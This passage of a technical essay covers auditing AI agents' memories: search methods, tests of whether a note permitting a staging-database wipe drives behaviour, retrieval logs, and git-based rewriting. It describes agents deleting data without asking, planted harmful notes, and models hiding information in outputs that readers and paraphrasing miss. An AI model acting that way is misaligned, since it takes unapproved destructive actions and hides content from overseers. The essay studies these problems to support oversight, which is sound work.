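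Reviewers can learn a lot from a small sample of notes if they compare each one with the conversation behind it. If a fifth of an agent's notes are unsupported, as in Liu and Zhao's data, a random sample of 20 will include at least one unsupported note about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99). An hour or two of checking could therefore show that a memory is unreliable. But a sample of 20 from a memory of 1,000 notes has a 2% chance of including any particular one, so it would probably miss the staging note. An engineer worried about permissions has to search for notes about them.

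## Which formats can be searched reliably?

An engineer auditing an agent needs a more complete search than the agent does. When someone asks for a clean test environment, the agent can stop searching once it has a few useful notes. An auditor checking the agent's notes on what it may do to databases needs to find all of them, or have good grounds for saying that there are none. If two notes contain the same information, the agent loses nothing by missing one, but an auditor who corrects only one leaves the other unchanged.

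The usual measure of search reliability is recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers how agents find tools, also uses a stricter measure called completeness, the share of requests for which the search finds every required item. Completeness can be much lower than recall. If ten notes concern a subject and a search has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

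### Four ways to search

Exact text search looks for a string of characters. The standard program for this is grep, which agents can run from a shell. A search for "wipe" finds "wiped" but not "wiping". Grep is the only one of the four methods whose empty result proves that what it searched for, the exact string, isn't in the files, though the belief may still be there, worded differently.

Keyword ranking scores each note by the words it shares with the query. The most common formula is BM25:

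score(q, d) = Σₜ ln(1 + (N − nₜ + 0.5) / (nₜ + 0.5)) × fₜ(k₁ + 1) / (fₜ + k₁(1 − b + b|d|/L))

The sum runs over the words t in the query. N is the number of notes, nₜ is the number of notes that contain t, and fₜ is the number of times t occurs in note d. |d| is the length of the note, and L is the average note length. The first factor makes rare words count for more. In the second, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and words count for less in long notes. k₁ and b control the strength of these effects.

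Suppose an agent searches 1,000 notes for "wipe" and "staging", and 3 notes contain "wipe" while 40 contain "staging". In a note of average length that contains each word once, "wipe" adds ln(286) ≈ 5.7 to the score and "staging" adds ln(24.7) ≈ 3.2. With the common settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, a second "wipe" in a note of the same length would raise that word's contribution by only 37.5%. Many systems reduce words to their stems, so "wiped" and "wiping" both count as "wipe". But the note "Reset the test data freely" contains neither query word, so it scores 0 whatever the settings.

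Vector search can find that note because it ranks notes by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the query's, and "reset" is close in meaning to "wipe". In agent-directed search, a model chooses the search terms, reads the results and tries again, using any of the other methods as tools. The model misses whatever it doesn't think to look for, and it decides when to stop.

The table shows how each method might handle three notes that all bear on wiping staging. The ranks for vector search are invented.

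| Search | "The staging database can be wiped without asking" | "Wiping staging went well in April" | "Reset the test data freely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grep for "wipe" | Found | Missed | Missed |
| BM25 with stemming for "wipe" | Found | Found | Missed |
| Vector search for "permission to wipe staging" | 1st | 2nd | 14th |
| Agent with grep | Found | Found if it tries "wiping" or "staging" | Found if it tries "reset" or "test data" |

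An auditor who reads only the first ten results of the vector search misses the last note. One who reads twenty finds it, but can't tell from the ranking whether there is a fourth note in 300th place. Setting a minimum score doesn't solve this, because an oddly worded permission can score lower than an irrelevant note about databases.

The length of the embeddings also limits which sets of k notes a vector search can return, as *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically. Suppose, for example, that each embedding is a single number, three notes have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a note's score is its number times the query's. A positive query ranks the notes 3, 2, 1 and a negative one ranks them 1, 2, 3, so no query can put notes 1 and 3 in the top two. Longer embeddings allow many more combinations, but even the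 best embedding models failed on the paper's test, which used very simple queries. An auditor looking for permissions about databases, payments and email may need a combination of notes that no single query returns.

### How agents do with each method

Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) reports that an agent using GPT-4o mini scored 74.0% on LoCoMo with the conversation histories stored in files. Mem0 had reported 68.5% for its best version at the time. The result is better evidence for letting an agent search repeatedly than for text search alone, although Letta presents it as a success for simple file tools. Letta's software had also embedded the files, and the agent had to start with a vector search before it could use grep. Letta also makes the system it tested, and it relied on Mem0's published score instead of running both systems.

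By current standards 74.0% is low. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists scores between 88.2% and 96.1% for five systems, all reported by the systems' makers. These tests used different answering models and judges, and sometimes a reranker, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better memory. Zep claims 94.7% for its own system, but a competitor measured it at 75.1%. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) also cites several reports from people who couldn't reproduce Mem0's published LoCoMo scores.

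A more informative study, *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), gave an agent BM25 search over raw chat logs, without summaries, embeddings or extracted facts. Each match came with the two exchanges before it and the two after it. The agent could restrict a search to certain dates, and the software hid conversations that earlier searches had already returned. The agent had at most four rounds to collect passages, and a separate step then wrote the answer from them.

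On about 2,800 questions from six tests, this system averaged 58.2%. HippoRAG 2, which builds a graph of facts in advance, averaged 53.2%, and a single BM25 search averaged 48.8%. All of them used GPT-4o mini, and Li and colleagues took the competing systems' scores from an earlier study. On questions that combined several facts, some of which had changed, their system scored only 8.8%, although no other system did better.

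Li and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5-mini and 50 questions from LongMemEval. The full system averaged 93.2%, but only 84.7% when limited to one search. It averaged 91.3%, about one question fewer, both when embeddings replaced BM25 and when the two were combined. Being able to search again mattered much more than the type of index.

Hiding a conversation from later searches once a search has returned it helps the agent but would be a problem in an audit. If the conversation contains two permissions and the first search shows only one, later searches will miss the other.

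Vector search has a clearer advantage when the agent can't search again. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of memory under the same conditions. Its vector and BM25 searches involved no model calls, so the agent couldn't rephrase a failed query. Vector search scored higher than BM25 on LoCoMo with all three models, by about 9 points with two of them and 2 points with the third. Zhu and Wu, whose agents can search repeatedly, found much smaller differences on LongMemEval: 94.0% with embeddings alone, 93.6% with grep and 93.4% with keyword ranking. Combining embeddings and keywords raised the score to 95.2%. Zhu and Wu explain that embeddings find paraphrases, while keywords find names, identifiers and rare terms that embeddings don't distinguish well.

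Results also depend on settings and software. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of difficult research questions, agents did better with embeddings than with BM25. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, adjusted BM25 for long documents, kept up to 1,000 results per search and gave the agent tools for browsing them. GPT-5's accuracy with BM25 rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% it had reached with embeddings.

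Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with vector search on 116 LongMemEval questions. In their first experiment, when the search results went straight into the context window, grep scored higher in all ten combinations of model and agent software, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. But in a second experiment, vector search scored higher in five of nine combinations on the complete histories. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second, on what appears to be the same task. One of the agent programs also began every question with 15 passages from a vector search, apparently even when the agent could then use only grep. Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep is better in general, and their results don't support a general ranking in either direction.

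### Folders, file names and the cost of looking

An agent that browses folders depends on where the files are. In *Librarian Agents*, Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to organize a collection of documents into folders of linked summaries for a second model to use. The second model could only list and read files. To test how much the arrangement mattered, the researchers kept the text the same but either removed the folders or moved files into the wrong ones. They tested 435 questions on 49 collections.

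| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens used in navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Original folders | 55.9% | 3,635 |
| No folders | 57.7% | 5,497 |
| Files in the wrong folders | 51.7% | 3,612 |

Each accuracy figure has a standard error of 2.6 to 2.9 points. Removing the folders therefore left accuracy about the same, but the agent used 51% more tokens. The drop after shuffling is suggestive but not conclusive. When files were in the wrong place, the agent used no more tokens than before, so it apparently didn't realize it needed to look further. The earlier study of filesystem memory likewise found that organized folders saved work without improving answers.

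Park, Yu and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* that listing folders and searching files accounted for about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their costs, averaged over several benchmarks. On a task that required finding information in a large set of documents, the share was 57% to 89% of turns. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per run when the documents had descriptive names and were in one folder, and 7 to 16 when they had random names and were in folders up to ten levels deep. On average, 42% of folder listings repeated one from another session, which a short saved index might have prevented. The benchmarks covered programming and document tasks rather than memory, but an agent searching its notes uses the same commands.

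Repeated searching also uses many tokens. In *LMEB* (2026), an agent with grep was better at finding LoCoMo memories than much smaller embedding models, but it averaged about 80,000 tokens per question for questions that required one memory and 209,000 for those that required several.

### Why a good score says little about an audit

In most of these tests, an agent gets full credit once it has enough information to answer, even if it has missed other relevant items. Hsu and colleagues measured how much an agent can miss in BrowseComp-Plus, where each answer depends on an average of about six documents in a collection of roughly 100,000. GPT-5.5 with BM25 answered 83.1% of the questions correctly. Its searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents somewhere in their long lists of results, but it looked at excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited just 58.9%. If those documents had been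 notes granting permissions, the agent would have neither opened nor cited about two in five of them, despite its 83% accuracy.

LongMemEval includes some questions about events that never happened, which the system has to decline to answer. An agent with a poor search also finds nothing, declines and gets the mark, so these questions don't test whether a system can prove that a record is absent. Ding and colleagues point out that memory benchmarks check whether the right content comes back but not whether the record is still authorized. A search that returned the expired staging permission could count as a success.

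Agents do much worse when the task is to find a complete set. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether research agents could find the papers that experts had cited on a topic. The best agent found 20.9% of them. Three newer agents found at most 25.1%, and they improved mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less precise. An auditor searching one agent's notes should find a larger share, because the research literature is harder to search and the experts' selection isn't the only reasonable one. But the result suggests that an agent that answers questions well may still fail to compile a full list.

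A long record of searches doesn't show that an audit was thorough, either. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared different agents on the same questions. Where they disagreed, the agents that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average and found far more of the key evidence. Agents that repeated similar queries were more likely to miss that evidence.

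### What a test of audit recall would measure

Testers would need a memory whose contents they knew. They could plant notes about a subject in many wordings, put some of them in summaries and old transcripts, and leave other subjects out entirely. The auditor, whether a person or a model, would then list every item on each subject or report that there were none. The test would measure recall, completeness and the number of notes the auditor had to read. It should also count false all-clears, in which the auditor reports no items on a subject that the memory does cover. None of the memory benchmarks above measures these.

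The amount of reading needs a limit, since anyone can achieve full recall by reading everything. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a limit of J = aR + b documents, where R is the number of relevant ones. With a = 2 and b = 10, an auditor could read 18 notes on a subject with four relevant notes and 10 on a subject with none. This makes scores comparable between large and small subjects, but it works only in tests where R is known. In a real audit, the auditor has to decide when to stop without knowing how many relevant notes remain.

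A random sample of the unread notes can help the auditor estimate how many relevant ones remain. Suppose the auditor reads the top 50 of 1,000 notes, then draws 300 at random from the other 950 and finds nothing relevant. If eight or more relevant notes remained, the sample would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time, so there are probably fewer than eight. But the sample would have missed a single remaining note, such as the staging permission, 68% of the time (650/950).

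To find a single dangerous note, it may be better to have a model read every note and judge whether it permits the agent to delete data. The 317-kilobyte memory in *RSIAgent* contains about 79,000 tokens, at roughly four bytes per token, which is slightly fewer than the agent in *LMEB* used to answer one simple question with grep. The model might misjudge a note such as "Reset the test data freely", but it would read the note without anyone having to guess the right search term. Planting similar notes in the memory would show how often the model misjudges them.

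### Searching learned memory

All these methods work on a vector store that keeps its sentences, because an auditor can export the text and search it like a file. Learned modules and weights have no separate items to match, rank or read in turn. The only general way to search them is to question the model or give it a task, then examine the response. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders also need a text that brings up the right subject, so an auditor who never mentions test databases may see no sign of the staging belief.

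If a model doesn't mention a belief, that is weak evidence that it doesn't have it. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that language models consistently contain factual knowledge that they don't express. In an extreme case, a model's internal processing identified the right answer perfectly, but the model was very unlikely to state it even once in repeated attempts. Suppose a belief has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each answer. An auditor who asked 1,000 times would have a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The auditor also wouldn't know the chance was 1 in 1,000, so they couldn't tell how many unsuccessful attempts would be enough.

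Huang and colleagues' comparison suggests that a memory can be hard to query and still affect behaviour. They trained an adapter on the same material the other systems stored as text. On LoCoMo, the adapter scored 0.38 and 0.40 with two models, compared with 0.56 and 0.58 for vector search. They attribute its poor results on a related test to new facts being "not directly inspectable or selectively queried". On household tasks in a text game, the adapter raised the larger model's success rate from 22.4% to 29.9% but lowered the smaller model's from 5.7% to 3.0%.

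If the developers kept the documents and conversations they used to train a module, an auditor can search those instead. With grep, the auditor might need only seconds to find the March conversation about staging. That would show what the module could have learned about wiping the database, but not whether it learned it, or whether it also drew a conclusion that appears nowhere in the text.

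## Does a readable note show how it affects the agent?

Anyone who opens the staging note can see that it permits the agent to wipe the database without asking, but not how the note affects the agent's behavior. The agent may ignore the note, or it may infer more than is written, for instance by treating every test database as disposable. The text may also carry information that a human reader doesn't notice.

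### How often agents ignore their notes

Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, followed individual notes through 8,000 runs of a coding agent on 500 real software problems. The agent used one of three memory systems: Mem0, TencentDB Agent Memory, or MemGovern, which supplies a fixed collection of lessons from GitHub. A language model read the record of each run and judged what the agent had done with each note. As evidence of use, it looked for a detail that only the note supplied, an explicit credit to the note, or a change of direction right after the agent received it. An action that only matched a note didn't count, because the agent might have planned it anyway.

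Most of the notes that reached the agent had nothing to do with its task. Of the relevant ones, 51% to 80% went unused, depending on the system. Some of these unused notes only repeated what the agent already knew, but 48% to 90% of them contained something new. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) likewise reports that agents ignored nearly half of the facts they had correctly retrieved.

When the agent did act on a note, it usually benefited. Of 714 such notes, 421 helped, 16 hurt, 64 made no difference, and 213 had an unclear effect. Yet the share of problems solved stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the share without memory, so these effects could not be seen from success rates alone.

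A note could also influence an agent in ways a judge would not recognize, for example by making the agent slightly bolder throughout a session. Xu and colleagues say their verdicts describe observed behavior, not what the agent would have done without the note, which one can find out only by changing the memory.

### What happens when researchers change the notes

Zhao and colleagues, who found that agents rely more on full records than on condensed lessons, tested four agent systems with 13 models in nine environments. They deleted the content of full records, shuffled the steps, or substituted records of unrelated tasks. For condensed lessons, they deleted or damaged the content, or replaced it with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols. They left the introductory lines in place, so the agent still saw something like "Here are two examples" even when no examples followed.

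The table shows some of their results for teams of agents doing household tasks in a text game.

| Model | Change to the memory | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Shuffled the steps in the agents' own past records | 75.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Replaced reference records with irrelevant ones | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Replaced condensed lessons with symbols | 78.4% | 77.6% |

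Zhao and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent whose only memory was condensed lessons. It did worse on all four groups of tasks when they removed the lessons completely, but replacing them with unrelated advice or symbols made little difference. Much of the benefit apparently didn't come from the lessons' content, which a comparison of the agent with and without memory would not have shown.

These results don't always mean that the agent ignored the lesson. One lesson was to refine a search that returns unrelated results, which a capable model would probably do anyway. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a damaged lesson, most of the words are still readable. They also measured task success, which can stay the same when behavior changes. An agent that asks before wiping staging and one that doesn't may both deliver a clean test environment, but asking gives somebody the chance to mention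 the customer's data.

### When an agent reads too much into a note

Zhao and colleagues also looked at tasks that the web agent completed without its lessons but failed with them. In one, a user wanted the names and prices of Anker chargers on a shopping site. The agent's lessons included advice for searches with incomplete or missing results. The advice was reasonable, but the agent applied it too soon, after one search, and told the user that it had found no such chargers. Without the lessons, it found several, priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

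The type of error depended on the model. With Qwen3-32B, 62% to 79% of these failures happened because the lessons distracted the agent from the user's goal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, distraction caused 19% to 45%, and half of the failures on map tasks happened because the agent jumped to conclusions based on past patterns. A reader couldn't have predicted this difference from the lessons alone.

Notes about people can also affect answers on other subjects. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a remembered preference may help with a recommendation but bias the answer to a factual question. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether a stored belief, such as a political opinion, sways an answer that should be neutral. The note may be accurate in both cases.

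The staging permission could affect other tasks in a similar way. The agent might infer that this team dislikes being asked for confirmation, then delete old backups without asking, although the note doesn't mention backups. An engineer has to test the agent on related tasks as well as on staging to find out whether this happens.

### A counterfactual test of the staging note

To test the note, an engineer can give a copy of the agent the June request many times, with an imitation of the staging database. Only half the runs include the note, and everything else stays the same. The engineer counts how often the agent asks before wiping in each half. Two further versions help to interpret the result. The numbers below are invented.

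| Version | Runs in which the agent asks first, out of 100 | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| Note as written | 38 | |
| Note removed | 86 | Whether the note matters |
| Note replaced by an unrelated one about staging | 84 | Whether any note about staging would have the same effect |
| Note as written, but customer data is visible in the database | 55 | Whether the agent notices that the permission no longer applies |

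Removing the note makes the agent ask in 48 more runs out of 100. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 36 and 60 percentage points. With ten runs of each version, the margin of error would be about three times as wide. The unrelated note has almost no effect, so the permission itself seems to cause the difference.

The agent wiped without asking in 62 runs with the note and 14 without it, so at least 48 of the 62 wipes (about 77%) depended on the note. The test can't show whether the real wipe in June also depended on it.

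The test in the last row keeps the note and changes the situation, which is the reverse of the usual test. *MemHarness* (2026) uses a language model to slightly edit the situation so that a previously useful memory becomes wrong. In one example, the memory contains advice to complete a purchase, but the edited price exceeds the buyer's $50 limit. In the staging test, the agent still wipes the database in 45 of 100 runs even though customer data is visible in it, which is a good reason to correct the note at once.

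When the agent sees a note can also matter. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compares runs without a memory to runs in which the agent sees the memory only at the first step, at every step, or only from the third step on. These comparisons show whether the memory changes the agent's first action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers. For example, an agent might read the staging permission and start preparing to wipe the database, then notice the customer's tables and stop.

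The engineer also has to measure the right behavior. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested robots whose memory was stored as internal data rather than written notes. The robots had to return a block to the tray it came from. The current view was the same whichever tray that was, so they had to rely on memory. Swapping the memory changed the robot's movements in all 64 pairs of tests, but the robot reliably chose the right tray with both memories in only 20 pairs. In another task, the swap changed the movements in all 24 pairs and never changed the choice of tray. Similarly, a test that counted any difference in the agent's reply would give the wrong answer if the staging note changed the wording but not whether the agent asked first.

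When Zhang and colleagues moved to physical robots, random variation between runs changed the movements about nine times as much as swapping the memory did. Comparing a single run with a note to a single run without it would therefore show very little about the note's effect.

Removing one note at a time can fail to show a note's effect when several notes support the same behavior. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a different system from Bhargava and Barrento's test of the same name, looks for harmful notes that an attacker planted through ordinary conversation. It replays each harmful event with one retrieved note missing, and also checks for notes that are inconsistent with similar ones. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, a fifth of the notes were harmful, and the attack succeeded 70% of the time. The table shows how often it still succeeded after each method removed the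 same number of notes.

| How the method chose notes to remove | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Most frequently retrieved | 67% |
| Replay alone | 32% |
| Inconsistency alone | 46% |
| Replay and inconsistency combined | 0% |

When the share of harmful notes increased from a fifth to a quarter, the attack succeeded 60% of the time despite the combined method. Removing one harmful note now had little effect because others supported the same answer, and the harmful notes were also consistent with one another. The coding agent could have this problem on a small scale. Its record that the April wipe went well may be enough to make it wipe staging again, even without the March permission. If the engineer removes each note separately and sees no change, both will look harmless. More runs with both notes removed would show their combined effect.

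### What a retrieval log adds

An engineer can use a retrieval log to choose which notes to test. The log has to include the exact text the model received and cover the rest of the session, because notes can affect later steps. In Xu and colleagues' runs, more than half of the notes that influenced the agent's actions first did so after the step in which they arrived.

Logs are better at ruling out influence than proving it. If the staging note never entered the context window during the June session, it can't have affected that session directly, although a summary based on it might have. If the note did enter, the agent may still have ignored it, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns.

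If an agent retrieves the same number of memories every time, a log of retrievals and outcomes can't determine how much any one memory contributes, however long the log is. Behnam (2026) proved this in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*.

Suppose an agent always retrieves two of three notes: the staging permission, a note on table names and a note on backups. The log shows this pattern:

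| Notes retrieved | How often the agent wipes without asking |
|---|---|
| Permission and table names | 60% |
| Permission and backups | 60% |
| Table names and backups | 20% |

Two explanations fit the log exactly. In the first, the agent would wipe without asking 20% of the time with no notes, the permission adds 40 percentage points, and the other notes add nothing. In the second, the agent would never do so with no notes, the permission adds 50 points, and each of the other notes adds 10. The log shows that the permission adds 40 points more than either of the other notes, but not how much it adds in total. A few sessions with no notes would distinguish the two explanations.

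Behnam checked 55 configurations on fourteen memory benchmarks and found none in which the log was enough to determine the value of even one memory. The remedy is to vary how many memories the agent retrieves and to include some relevant ones that it rarely sees. On one large set of questions, this raised the share of memories with a measurable value from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on that set but rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) also measures how useful an agent's memories are by changing what the agent retrieves.

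Removing a note to test its effect is risky in a working agent if the note is an instruction to ask before deleting data. Replaying past requests on a copy of the agent is safer. Another approach is to estimate which sentences in the context window led to an action, as *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) does. That study used only eight specially constructed runs, so its method is better suited to choosing which notes to test than to replacing the tests.

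### Information that readers don't notice

All these tests concern notes whose meaning is plain. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, a position paper by Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), discusses "implicit memory", which is information that a model hides in its ordinary output and recovers when it receives that output again. This needs no memory system, because people often give a model its own work back, for instance when they ask it to revise code it wrote the week before. An agent's notes are an even more direct route, since the agent writes them to read later.

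Salem and colleagues showed that current models can carry hidden information in their outputs through a series of separate requests when someone instructs or trains them to. The models behaved differently once enough of it had accumulated. The researchers don't claim that current models do this without such instruction or training, but suggest that future ones might if it helped them with long tasks. The hidden information would also be hard to erase, because a model may later receive an older copy of its output that still contains it.

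The closest test in agent memory is *StegoMemory* (Mukhopadhyay and Nair, 2026), in which agents were instructed to hide content. The hidden content appeared in 41% of responses but survived the step that writes the memory in only 30% of trials, and the largest loss occurred at that step. This shows that a readable memory can carry hidden content, but it doesn't show that agents hide content there without being told to.

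Text can also pass on a trait that nobody deliberately encoded in it. In one experiment, researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, a copy of the original model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. Automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal. Further training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases increased another copy's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points, compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral copy. The increase was 11 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and the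 result for owls could have been chance. Even paraphrases of sentences that insulted dolphins increased the preference for them by 18 points.

These experiments changed the model's weights, whereas an agent with text memory only reads its notes, so the experiments are most relevant to learned modules. An auditor could read every document used to train such a module and find nothing about dolphins. There is less evidence that text can pass on traits without training, although *Mind Viruses* (2026) cites work in which one agent shifts others' dispositions through interaction without either side noticing.

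The effect also has limits. Gisler and colleagues used the same small model to write the sentences and to learn from them, and they report mixed results from other studies of transfer between different models. They also cite an earlier finding that transfer weakens when the learning model's task is worded differently. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to training with LoRA adapters. Other research suggests that auditors might be able to detect such traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the transfer through paraphrases, using a preference for tigers, and traced it to a single direction in the model's activations. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), one method turned data from a dog-loving model into a readable description of someone passionate about dogs, but three other methods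 produced nothing about dogs from the same data.

### Whether rewriting removes hidden content

An obvious defense is to paraphrase every note before storing it. Salem and colleagues expect this to work against only some kinds of hidden content. Simple kinds are easy to remove automatically, while subtler kinds are more likely to survive but are also harder for a model to produce reliably. In Mukhopadhyay and Nair's trials, ordinary memory writing removed a little over a quarter of the hidden content, so routine rewriting helps but is far from enough.

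The choice of paraphrasing model also matters. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the paraphrases carried the trait because the model that wrote them had it. An agent that rewrites its own notes may therefore reintroduce whatever the rewriting was meant to remove. Using a different model might be safer, but this needs testing. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced a text and checking that model directly for unwanted traits.

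A stricter defense is to replace free text with fixed fields. Suppose a permission note has four fields: one of ten databases, one of five actions, yes or no, and an expiry date within the next year. That allows 36,500 different notes, so each can carry at most about 15 bits of information, hidden or not. An agent could still spread a longer message over many notes. Fixed fields also leave no room for the reason behind a permission. Such formats seem to be largely untested in real agent memories.

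An engineer can also apply the counterfactual test to a suspicious note by rewriting it plainly and comparing the agent's behavior with each version. If the agent asks before wiping far less often with the original, something in that note's wording affects its behavior. The cause might be hidden content or an ordinary difference in emphasis. The test can detect only effects on the tasks the engineer thought to include.

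## Should memory be appended to or rewritten?

An engineer who rewrites a suspicious note to test it can compare the two versions. When an agent updates its own notes, the earlier version may not survive. An append-only log keeps it by adding new entries without changing old ones, while in-place rewriting replaces the old text.

Suppose the coding agent stores the staging permission on 4 March. On 11 June a developer tells it that a customer has been using the database since 1 June. With an append-only log, the memory now has two entries:

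```
4 March: The staging database can be wiped without asking
11 June: A customer has been using staging since 1 June, so ask before wiping it
```

With in-place rewriting, it has one sentence:

```
A customer is using staging, so ask before wiping it
```

The rewritten note is safer for the agent, because a search of the log may still return the old permission. The log is better for the engineer, who can see from it why the agent wiped staging in April. The rewritten note gives no sign that the agent ever had permission. If the developer was thinking of a different database on 11 June, the original note can be restored only from the log.

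ChatGPT now rewrites its memory in the background. Bronsdon (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* that Anthropic introduced a similar process in 2026.

### What git adds to a rewritten file

If the notes are in a git repository, as in Letta's MemFS, the agent can rewrite a file while git keeps every committed version. Git can show the difference between two versions, called a diff. For the June correction it would look like this:

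```
 - Production: read-only access
-- The staging database can be wiped without asking
+- A customer is using staging, so ask before wiping it
```

A minus sign in the first column marks a line the commit removed, and a plus sign marks a line it added. The other dashes are list bullets in the notes.

`git blame` shows the commit, author and date of the last change to each line of a file. In April, an engineer could use it to learn that the agent added the permission on 4 March. In July it would not help because, according to Git's manual, it gives no information about deleted or replaced lines. The engineer would have to search the history instead. `git log -S "wiped without asking"` lists the commits that added or removed that phrase, but the engineer has to know or guess the wording.

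"git revert" undoes a commit by adding a new one with the opposite change, so the history contains both the mistake and its repair. This works well for small commits. Letta also offers a defragmentation process, in which a subagent splits large files, merges duplicates and reorganizes the memory into 15 to 25 files. If that process dropped the words "ask before wiping" from one line, reverting its commit would also undo the useful tidying. It would be better to restore the line by hand, but the engineer would first have to find it in a diff that covers most of the memory. Tidying also makes "git blame" less useful, because git attributes every reworded line to the tidying commit instead of the one that introduced the idea.

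Git also handles simultaneous edits better than Letta's older memory blocks. Each background subagent can work in its own copy of the repository, and git merges the copies afterwards. If an engineer corrects the staging line while a subagent is rewriting it, git reports a conflict, whereas a memory block would keep the last write without warning. An agent that resolves the conflict may still discard the engineer's correction.

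Git can't show why the model made a change. Letta's agents write a message for each commit, but the message can be vague or wrong. A message such as "Tidy environment notes" could accompany a commit that removed an important condition. Git also doesn't record which conversation led to the change unless the software puts a session number in the message. With that number and a stored transcript, an engineer could give a copy of the agent the same conversation and the old file several times to see how often it makes the same edit. The engineer could then remove one remark from the conversation and see whether the agent still makes the edit.

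### How rewriting loses detail

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a sudden loss of information that they call context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites its whole memory after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without this kind of memory.

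This single episode shows that nothing in the method prevented such a collapse, but not how often collapses happen. *Agentic Context Engineering* proposes a remedy, called ACE, that stores memory as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. After each task, a model proposes a few new items and ordinary software merges them into the list, so the model can't rewrite everything else. A further step removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. Adding items this way should also make changes easier to review, because a diff would contain a few new items rather than a whole new text.

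Repeated small updates can also damage memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds. Both methods used the same information, so the loss came from how the model updated its memory.

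One cause was that the model removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. After a few rounds of tidying, a careful version of the staging note, such as "staging can be wiped while no customer uses it", could easily become "staging can be wiped", and the edit would look harmless in a diff. The model also merged lessons from puzzles that had little in common, and when it saw many similar puzzles, it wrote lessons that failed on slight variations.

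Dylan Zhang and colleagues ran the same stream of puzzles with different limits on what the model could do to its lessons, to find out which part of the process caused the damage.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
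| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the full records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The first and third rows differ only in whether the model could rewrite lessons, and forbidding it raised accuracy by 20.8 points. Compared with pure appending, though, accuracy was 14 points higher when the model could delete lessons and 20 points higher when it couldn't see earlier lessons while writing new ones. Old, faulty lessons evidently did harm when they stayed in view, even if the model didn't rewrite them. Keeping the full records worked best, probably because a model loses some detail as soon as it turns a record into a lesson. But records grow without limit, and Dylan Zhang and colleagues don't regard keeping them all as a long-term solution.

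Better models had the same problem. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise or delete anything in its memory. With GPT-5.5, the agent's accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. A weaker model can also degrade lessons written by a stronger one. When GPT-5.4 wrote a set of lessons and the much smaller GPT-5-nano took over updating them, they became less useful to all three models that relied on them.

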